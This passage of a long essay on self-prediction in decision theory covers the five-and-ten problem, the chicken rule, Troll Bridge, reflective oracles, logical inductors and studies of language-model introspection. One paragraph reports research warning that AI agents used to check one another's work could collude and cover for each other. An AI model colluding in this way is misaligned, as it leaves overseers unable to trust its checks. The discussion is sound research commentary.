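or "if I output a, the payoff is u". It then performs the act with the highest payoff it has proved. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can prove facts about programs because one can code programs and their runs as numbers. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

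The sentence "X ⊃ Y", read as "if X, then Y", is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. If the agent does not take a ten-dollar bill, it is true that if it takes the bill it gets nothing, and also true that if it takes the bill it gets a million dollars.

There is a reason to use such a weak "if" all the same. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider two identical programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who treats the other's move as fixed gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But the two programs cannot make different moves. An agent that reasons from the source code can prove that if it cooperates it gets 2, and that if it defects it gets 1, so it cooperates. It finds its copy without anyone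 having to point it out. Pearl's method of intervening on one output while leaving the rest alone would miss the connection. (Many decision theorists think that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, so they would not count this as an advantage.)

### Löb's theorem

An essay in Inference describes how the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, one that is true if and only if PA does prove it. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 implies that PA proves any such sentence. It states that, for any sentence P,

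if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising because, if PA is sound, the sentence is true for every P, so one might expect PA to prove it for every P.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves L. Then PA also proves that L is provable, and together these give a proof of P. Hence if L is provable, so is P, and PA proves this implication too. The theorem assumes that PA proves "if P is provable, then P". Combining the two implications, PA proves "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L and, by the argument above, P.

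The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, often used this theorem. In an introduction reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### How the agent takes the smaller bill

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. Its program searches for a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise, it takes the ten. This looks safe, since five dollars is less than ten.

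Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. S gives the 5 a higher payoff, so the agent takes the 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning uses only the source code of A and U, so PA can prove it.
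5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds the proof of S and takes the 5. Thinking longer would not help the agent, because S is true and every step of the proof is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

S is in effect a prediction of what the agent will do. PA can prove from U's source code that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10. Together with S, this implies that the agent does not take the 10. Conversely, a proof that the agent takes the 5 gives a proof of S. The agent's rule therefore amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the 5, take the 5". *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a more extreme version, in which an agent chooses between coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100, and chooses death if it can prove that it will. By Löb's theorem, it chooses death. The agent with the two bills also treats a proof that it will do something as a reason to do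 it, though nobody would regard such a proof as a reason.

The prediction that the agent will take the 5 and the prediction that it will take the 10 are both self-consistent, since each comes true if the agent makes it. If PA is consistent and proved that the agent takes the 10, the agent would find no proof that the 5 pays more, and it would take the 10. The agent resembles the conformist, for whom both announcements are correct. It takes the 5 because it does so whenever it finds a proof that the 5 pays more, and takes the 10 only if its search fails. PA can prove what happens if the agent finds a proof, but proving that the search will fail would require assuming that PA is consistent.

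Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the bills differently is a slight cheat. An agent that treated them alike could search for any proofs about payoffs, shortest first, and compare the payoffs. It would take the 10 here, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But if someone replaces U with a more complicated program that gives the same payoffs, the non-spurious proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, and the agent may find a spurious one first.

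People offered a 5 and a 10 know they will take the 10, and they take it. If a woman imagines taking the 5 instead, she may think she would have to be blind, but she still sees that she would end up with less. So certainty about one's own act need not interfere with choosing, as Hieronymi argued against Ginet. The agent goes wrong because it evaluates the 10 using the information that it will not take the 10, which is irrelevant to the bill's worth.

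### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", which Benson-Tilsen (2014) examines in *UDT with Known Search Order*. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, the family of proposals these agents belong to.) Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each act *a* whether PA proves that the agent will not do *a*. If it finds such a proof, it does *a* at once.

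To apply the rule without a limit on proof length, the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. An ordinary search for a proof that does not exist would never end.

Suppose PA proved that the agent will not take the 10. The chicken rule would make the agent do something PA had proved it would not do, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, this cannot happen, so PA cannot prove of either bill that the agent will not take it. PA also cannot prove that the agent will take the 5, because that would imply that it will not take the 10. A sound agent with the chicken rule therefore cannot prove which act it will choose, and the rule never triggers.

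This also blocks S. PA proves that taking the 10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the 10, which it cannot do. The agent can therefore find only the correct payoffs, so it takes the 10.

An agent can get the same protection by looking for the best payoffs first, as Soares and Fallenstein's does. If PA proved that such an agent would not take the 5, it would also prove that taking the 5 pays the highest sum on the agent's list, which would lead the agent to take it. Benson-Tilsen shows that for a simple class of agents that know the order of their own search, no other order guarantees the best result. He is dissatisfied with this because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep this search order.

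An observer who has the same source code and adds the axiom that PA is sound can prove that the agent takes the 10, which the agent itself cannot prove. He can go through the reasoning of the last few paragraphs and conclude that the rule never comes into play. If the same axiom were added to the system in which the rule checks for proofs, the rule would apply to proofs in the stronger system too, and the agent would again be unable to prove what it will choose.

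The observer needs stronger axioms only because the agent has an oracle. A real program must eventually stop searching, so it can apply the rule only to proofs up to a certain length. PA can then prove what the program will do by tracing its run step by step. But that proof must be longer than any the rule covers, or the program would have found it and done something else. An observer with the same axioms and more time could therefore predict what the program will do.

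### MacKay's chooser and the program

The agent and its observer look much like the woman at breakfast and the man behind the glass. The table applies MacKay's argument to both cases. In the right-hand column, giving the agent a prediction means adding it to the agent's axioms as a statement about the agent with that new axiom.

| MacKay's chooser | The agent with the chicken rule |
|---|---|
| Her brain is a deterministic system. | Its source code and its oracle's answers fix its output. |
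| She cannot gain a belief without a change in her brain. | It cannot gain an axiom without a change in the program. |
| A silent observer can predict her choice. | An observer who assumes that PA is sound can prove that it takes the 10. |
| If she believes the uncorrected slip, her brain is no longer as the slip describes. | If it accepts "you will take the 10", it can prove that it will not take the 5, so it takes the 5. |
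| A corrected slip may exist, which is true if she believes it. | No corrected slip exists, because after "you will take the 5" it takes the 10. |
| She would not be wrong to reject either slip. | It would not be wrong to reject either prediction. |

By MacKay's two questions, then, no prediction of the agent's choice has an unconditional claim to its assent. But the contrary box passes that test too, and the agent passes for a similar reason: an engineer wrote a rule that makes it act against its own proofs. Without the rule, the five-and-ten agent can prove what it will do and then does it. MacKay thought that any chooser was in the woman's position simply because a chooser's beliefs are part of the chooser's brain. These programs don't support so general a claim.

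The rule also covers choices that MacKay's argument does not, such as Coghill's, whose dislike of beans decides what he does even after he hears the prediction. The agent strongly prefers the 10, but that preference does not affect how it responds to a proof. If it ever proved that it would not take the 5, it would take the 5, even if the alternative were a million, which would seem unhinged in a person. The rule makes the agent's choice logically indeterminate however good its reasons are.

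MacKay also claims that the chooser lacks no knowledge, which is even harder to defend for a program than for a person. A fixed program's output, given its oracle's answers, is a mathematical fact, true for the program as well as for the observer. When the observer gives the program his theorem, he creates a new program with different axioms. The new program can accept the theorem as a truth about the old one, much as the woman could accept Watkins's conditional about what she would have eaten if nobody had told her anything.

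A program can also contain both MacKay's chooser and his silent observer. One part could decide by the chicken rule while another assumes that PA is sound and proves that the program will take the 10, much like the machine that predicted its own display in a private log. The prediction is correct as long as the first part never reads it.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule does not rule out every strange proof. In *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. In the purely logical version, the troll does so if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, in which case the agent could have proved anything. The agent looks for the highest payoffs first, so it would avoid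 the five-and-ten problem.

If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge is safe. Yet the agent can prove the sentence T, "if I cross, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves T and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved a better payoff for crossing, such as 10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent does not cross. But PA can also check that the agent, having found the proof of the better payoff, does cross. So PA is inconsistent.
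4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if T is provable, T is true. PA can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves T.

The agent stays on its side and wades. Its caution is understandable, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would have exploded, which is strange because it is reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

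A commenter on the post defends the reasoning. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. The reply compares this with chess. A player considering a surprising move should not think, "I would have to be mad to play that, so the rest of my game would be terrible." She might then reject a good move only because it seemed mad, an impression that came only from her always avoiding it.

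The commenter is right that the inference is valid. For someone who knows how the agent works, seeing it cross would be excellent evidence that PA is inconsistent. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, and the consistency of arithmetic does not depend on its decision. According to the post, the agent treats its own actions as if they were observations. A different default action would block this proof, though one can then change the troll's rule to match.

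Without something like the chicken rule, agents are misled by spurious proofs about actions they know they will not take, but even with it, they can wrongly conclude that they should not make a safe crossing. Agents that weigh probabilities instead of requiring proof face a version of the same problem.

### When someone else reads the code

The chicken rule prevents the agent, and anyone limited to the same proofs, from predicting the agent's choice. Other readers of its source code can still predict it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the programmers don't tell the agent their prediction, and cooperate if and only if they expect the agent to. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that cooperates gets an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and one that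 defects gets an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

The agent never learns the prediction, so it cannot deliberately defy it. The prediction still matters to the agent because the programmers act on it. A causal decision theorist will object that the programmers have already made their prediction by the time the agent chooses, and that defecting then brings 1 more whatever they predicted. Both sides accept that the agent's choice is determined and that somebody else has probably foreseen it, but they disagree about what the agent should do given that.

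Hiding a prediction from a program takes more than sealing it in an envelope, because an agent that can also read the predictor's source code may be able to repeat the calculation. The prediction then counts as revealed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

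DupocBot cooperates with its own copy if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. If there is a short enough proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion is true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists. Because the programs are identical, each one also predicts its own action when it proves that its copy will cooperate. The reasoning is the same as in the five-and-ten problem, except that here the self-fulfilling proof leads to the better outcome.

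The chicken rule would spoil this. A program with the rule defects if it proves that it will cooperate. If DupocBot uses the same axioms as a sound agent with the rule, it cannot prove that the agent will cooperate, so it defects. The rule makes the agent unpredictable to itself, and therefore also to a partner that would have cooperated if it could have predicted that the agent would.

Most AI systems know much less about each other than this. One system may be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or may know only that the same company built them both. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also model programs that receive only a probability distribution over what their opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable, and it also led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful programs become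 more common. They regard this as a warning, because developers may use AI agents to check one another's work, and those agents could cooperate by covering for each other. The experiments used simple programs, so they do not show how deployed systems behave. But they give developers who rely on such checks a reason to limit what each agent can find out about the other.

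## Programs that assign probabilities to their own actions

The chicken rule protects a program from misleading proofs by ensuring that it can never prove what it will do. A program that works with probabilities can estimate what it will do next. It might be 80 per cent confident that it will take the ten-dollar bill, and such an estimate can be accurate even if the program reacts against it.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

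If a contrary voter tosses a fair coin on hearing that she is exactly 50 per cent likely to vote yes, that forecast is correct. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) extend this idea to programs in general. They imagine an oracle that a program can consult about any program, including itself. Each question names a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

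Suppose a contrary program, C, asks whether C itself outputs 1 with a probability above one half. If the oracle says yes, C outputs 0, and if it says no, C outputs 1. Let x be the chance that the oracle says yes. Then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, which leaves three cases:

1. If 1 − x is above one half, the oracle must always say yes. Then x is 1 and C never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
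2. If 1 − x is below one half, the oracle must always say no. Then x is 0 and C always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. If 1 − x is exactly one half, the oracle may say yes half the time, and everything is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer C's question with even odds, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that a single oracle can obey the rules for all programs at once.

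C now has a correct expectation about itself, but that expectation doesn't specify an output, and C never gets a correct prediction of a particular one. When the oracle answers yes, C outputs 0. The answer is still correct, because at the boundary "yes" means only that the probability is at least one half. Someone who overheard the answer could predict C's output, but C would falsify that prediction if it received it and treated it the same way.

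The same device settles Scriven's contest between a predictor and an opponent with the same data, which game theorists call Matching Pennies. Each player picks heads or tails, and the predictor wins if the two match. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if both players consult the same reflective oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In this game, each player picks heads half the time, so the predictor is right half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share one oracle, but they think the assumption is sensible for a single program predicting itself.

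No ordinary program can fully replace the oracle. The best available substitute produces a series of guesses that approach the answers of some reflective oracle, but it never indicates how close they are. The oracle also relies on chance, so C's source code does not determine C's output, and a determined agent would need some other way to be uncertain about itself.

### A market in sentences about its own prices

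*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a deterministic program, called a logical inductor, that is uncertain about mathematics. Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. The probabilities work like prices for shares that pay a dollar if the sentence is true. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, if nobody has a quick way to work out certain very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 10 cents. If it stayed at 20 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by continuing to sell such shares.

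The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, so a logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about programs, including sentences about its own probabilities. Consider the sentence "On day n, the logical inductor assigns this sentence a probability below 80%." If it assigns 60% that day, the sentence is true and the probability was too low. If it assigns 90%, the sentence is false and the probability was too high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities assigned to such sentences converge to 80% as n increases.

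The proof requires traders to adjust their trades continuously as the price changes, so they cannot buy heavily at every price below 80 cents and suddenly sell at every price above it. This gives the inductor a fixed point to find, just as a dial and dimmers would give one to the contrary box. The sentence still switches abruptly from true at 79.9999 cents to false at 80.0001, but the price ends up so close to 80 that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

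Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are in this claim: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80 per cent confident that this claim is true." If you become sure that the claim is true, you make it false, and if you become sure that it is false, you make it true. A reasoner who behaved like the inductor would keep her confidence so close to 80 per cent that she could not tell whether the scanner would show it above or below that level.

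A probability can therefore pass a test that MacKay thought no revealed prediction of a choice could pass. Over a long series of such sentences, an inductor would be wrong to charge 60 cents or 95 cents, and only a price very close to 80 cents would not be a mistake. But the inductor cannot learn from this price whether today's sentence is true. The friend with the scanner can find out, but if he announced the answer in time to change the price, the announcement might make the answer false.

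The inductor also learns to predict its own prices in less paradoxical cases. If a simple rule generates sentences that say its prices will fall within certain limits, it eventually becomes nearly certain that the true ones are true and the others are false. This guarantee covers only the long run, so the inductor may still be wrong about itself on any particular day. It also generally trusts its future opinions, so its estimate today matches the estimate it expects to make tomorrow. It makes an exception for paradoxical sentences, such as one that says its own price next week will be below 50 cents. If the inductor assumes that next week's price will be exactly 50 cents, it gives the sentence almost no chance of being true, because the sentence would then be false and its future price too high.

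Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms* uses such prices to build programs that act. The simplest outputs "left" if it assigns that output a probability below 50 per cent, and "right" otherwise. This program is like C without the oracle's coin. It is deterministic, but its predictions of its own output approach even odds. It may output "left" many times in a row without its predictor being able to exploit the pattern. An observer with enough computing time could work out every output in advance, as MacKay's silent observer could, but the program itself can do no better than even odds.

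### When an option has no expected value

An agent that chooses by expected payoff has to ask what it would get if it took each option. One way is to use conditional probability:

P(payoff u | act a) = P(u and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it will not do a, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, and the formula gives no answer. An agent certain to take one bill therefore has no expected payoff for the other, so it can't compare the two. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, certainty about its own act let the agent prove absurd things about the other bill.

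Near-certainty is hardly better. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a rich trader in the inductor's market who makes conditional bets, which are cancelled if the condition is not met. Suppose he bets that the program will get nothing if it takes the 10. The program uses the resulting price as its probability and takes the 5, so his bet is cancelled. Traders lose money only on bets that are settled, so he can keep making the same bet without losing anything.

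Garrabrant gives a similar case in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. A program that picks whichever side it predicts will win more often may go right forever, because it wrongly predicts that left will lose and never goes left to test the prediction. In the discussion after the talk, David Manheim compares this to a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The robot will not cross an empty street because it has never crossed one and so has no basis for predicting what would happen if it did.

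The usual fix is exploration. Whenever the program assigns an option a probability below some small number ε, such as 0.01, it takes that option. It learns what each option brings, and in Garrabrant's example it eventually goes left in all but a fraction ε of rounds. This is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, and it puts into practice the weak version of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. For the program, the ban on certainty has a practical purpose, because without it the program would have no reliable estimate of what its rejected options would bring.

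A program that makes a thousand decisions a day and explores on one in a thousand will deliberately choose an action it considers inferior about once a day, and one such action could be disastrous. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent able to edit itself would remove its exploration step as it matured, because it would expect to do better without it.

A less obvious problem arises when someone else acts on a prediction of what the program will do. Suppose the program receives the bill it takes, plus 100 dollars times the probability it assigned beforehand to taking the 5-dollar bill. Let ε be 0.01.

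| Usual choice | Payoff from the 5 | Payoff from the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 5, with probability 0.99 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| The 10, with probability 0.99 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The program would earn far more if it habitually took the 5. But in any given round its probability is already set, so its experiments always show that taking the 10 brings 5 dollars more. It ends up in the bottom row, usually getting 11 dollars instead of 104. *Two Major Obstacles* treats this as a failure, and describes a program that similarly learns to defect against an opponent who is trying to imitate it. A causal decision theorist would accept the experimental results and favor taking the 10. Either way, exploration measures what an act brings when the program does it as an experiment, which may differ from what the act would bring if the program did it for its usual reasons.

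A program that explores less and less over time can explore too rarely on particular sets of days. If it explored with a chance of 1/n on day n, its expected number of experiments on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would total only about 0.11. A rich trader could mislead it on those days alone. According to a reply published with Garrabrant's talk, the program can still explore ever more rarely overall, provided it never stops exploring within any set of days that it could quickly compute.

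The agents in *Reflective Oracles* need no exploration, because they do not use conditional probability. In one example, the world pays 20 dollars if the agent outputs 0 and 15 if it outputs 1. The agent considers what the world would pay if someone replaced its output with a 0 or a 1. That question has an answer however unlikely either output is. But Fallenstein and colleagues give the agent a correct model of what would follow from each act, as McCarthy did with greedy John. An agent without such a model has to learn one. People rarely have to take a five-dollar bill over a ten to learn what it would be like, because they have handled money before and assume it works the same way in new cases. A commenter on Garrabrant's talk makes this point and adds that the assumption relies on the world being orderly in ways that logic does not guarantee.

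### Universal agents that forecast their own behaviour

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that could learn to do well in any computable environment. It considers all such environments and plans over every sequence of actions it might take, which no real computer could do. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how Self-AIXI keeps a collection of strategies it might be following and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. It values an action by estimating the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as the collection predicts.

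Levi could accept this calculation, because in Wyeth and colleagues' definition the agent's forecasts of itself start with the action after the present one. The collection also assigns a probability to the present action, but the agent does not use it to value that action. Self-AIXI treats its later actions the way Rabinowicz's player treats his. That player stops and takes 9 because he gets the last move right too rarely to risk going on for 10.

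Such a forecast can persist because the program acts on it. Suppose a program in the player's position considers two descriptions of itself. In one, it gets the last move right 95 per cent of the time, and in the other, 50 per cent. It first gives them equal weight. After one correct last move, the weight of the better description rises to about 66 per cent, and the program puts its chance of getting the next one right at about 79 per cent. Going on is then worth about 7.9, so it stops and takes the 9. Four correct last moves in a row would have raised the forecast above the 90 per cent it needs. But if the program always stops, it never makes those moves, and the forecast stays too low even if it would now play every last move correctly.

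Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues find gaps in the proof. For example, the proof assumes that the agent's actual strategy is among those the agent considers, without showing that any suitable collection of strategies has this property. A strategy that takes account of every candidate in a collection may easily differ from all of them, just as the contrary program differs from any definite prediction of it. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a collection that contains the agent's own strategy, but they leave another technical condition in the proof unaddressed. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead adds exploration to Self-AIXI. This makes it possible to prove, without the disputed assumptions, that the agent's performance eventually comes within some margin of the best possible, where the margin depends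 on how much the agent explores.

Self-AIXI still keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls such an agent "decoupled", because it does not model itself as part of its environment. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, a decoupled agent has no direct way to treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's. The paper develops agents that predict themselves and their surroundings together, using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. These agents address an older problem, which jessicata (2015) explains in *Forum Digest*. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting any computable sequence, loses its guarantee of accuracy when the predictor helps produce the sequence. The constructions show that an embedded predictor can have consistent beliefs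 about a world that contains it, but they require idealised computation, so they do not show how accurately any existing system models itself.

### Language models predicting themselves

A language model repeatedly calculates how likely each possible next word is and then picks one. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. Unlike the programs above, which read their source code, it does not read the numbers that make it up, so if it can predict itself, it must do so in some other way.

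In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations. A question might describe a choice and ask whether the model would take the more wealth-seeking option. They then compared the answer with what the model did when it faced the choice. To find out whether the model had any special knowledge of itself, they trained a second model to predict the first from examples of its behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that the trained models predicted themselves better than other models could. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

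Similarity may explain the advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a later study which found that models predict other models better the more alike they are. Since every model is most like itself, it should be its own best predictor even without looking inward. The study found no further benefit from being the same model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* concludes that models do model themselves better than they model others, because they share their own learned concepts, but that these results do not show any awareness of how they work. This is a reasonable reading, since a woman may predict her twin's breakfast better than a stranger could by imagining what she herself would order, without any access to her twin's brain.

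*Can LLMs Introspect?* reviews an experiment that controls for some of what a model could guess. Researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condominium or refrigerator to buy. Each option had five numerical features, and the researchers gave each person random preferences among them, so the models could not infer the weights from common sense. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each feature. The reports correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for versions without this training. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation, so the reports were informative but far from complete. The models may also have learned the preferences as facts about themselves during training, without observing how they decide, as a person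 might remember being told that she is stingy.

Models have done worse on other tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the evidence for privileged self-access mixed.

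*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests whether what a model says about itself in one context predicts how it behaves in others, using the behaviour of other models as a baseline. This control is demanding because a model that says it would correct a user's mistake may be right only because most models would. The paper's subtitle describes what language models say about themselves as "generic". The paper also finds that more capable models do not describe themselves better across contexts. Other reports have found that more capable models are better at noticing when researchers have altered their internal activity, but that is a different ability from predicting one's own behaviour.

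*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes tasks closer to the ones philosophers discuss. In one, a model has to name the first, second or third word it would write in answer to a question. In another, it gets an ethical dilemma and has to predict, without solving it yet, the probabilities it will give to two actions after reasoning step by step. This separates the two questions that Liu and Price's guesthouse owner asked about toast. A separate prompt asks for the model's immediate judgment, for comparison with its prediction.

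None of the tests described here shows a model its own prediction before it acts. The study of random preferences collected choices and reports in separate conversations, so that the models could not work out their weights by reading their earlier choices. If a model wrote "my first word will be *The*" and then answered in the same conversation, it could make the prediction true by copying it. A conformist can predict itself perfectly in this way without knowing anything about itself. But because of the separation, these experiments measure concealed predictions, which MacKay and Ismael both accept can be accurate, so no score, high or low, would be evidence for or against their claims about revealed predictions.

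A test relevant to those claims would give a model the same choice between two options three times, starting from the same state each time, once with no prediction, once after telling it that it will choose the first option, and once after telling it that it will choose the second. The results would show whether the model ignores predictions, conforms to them or defies them, and so whether anyone could truthfully tell it what it was about to do. Experimenters would also have to vary the reasons for each option to find out whether the model's response to a prediction depends on those reasons.
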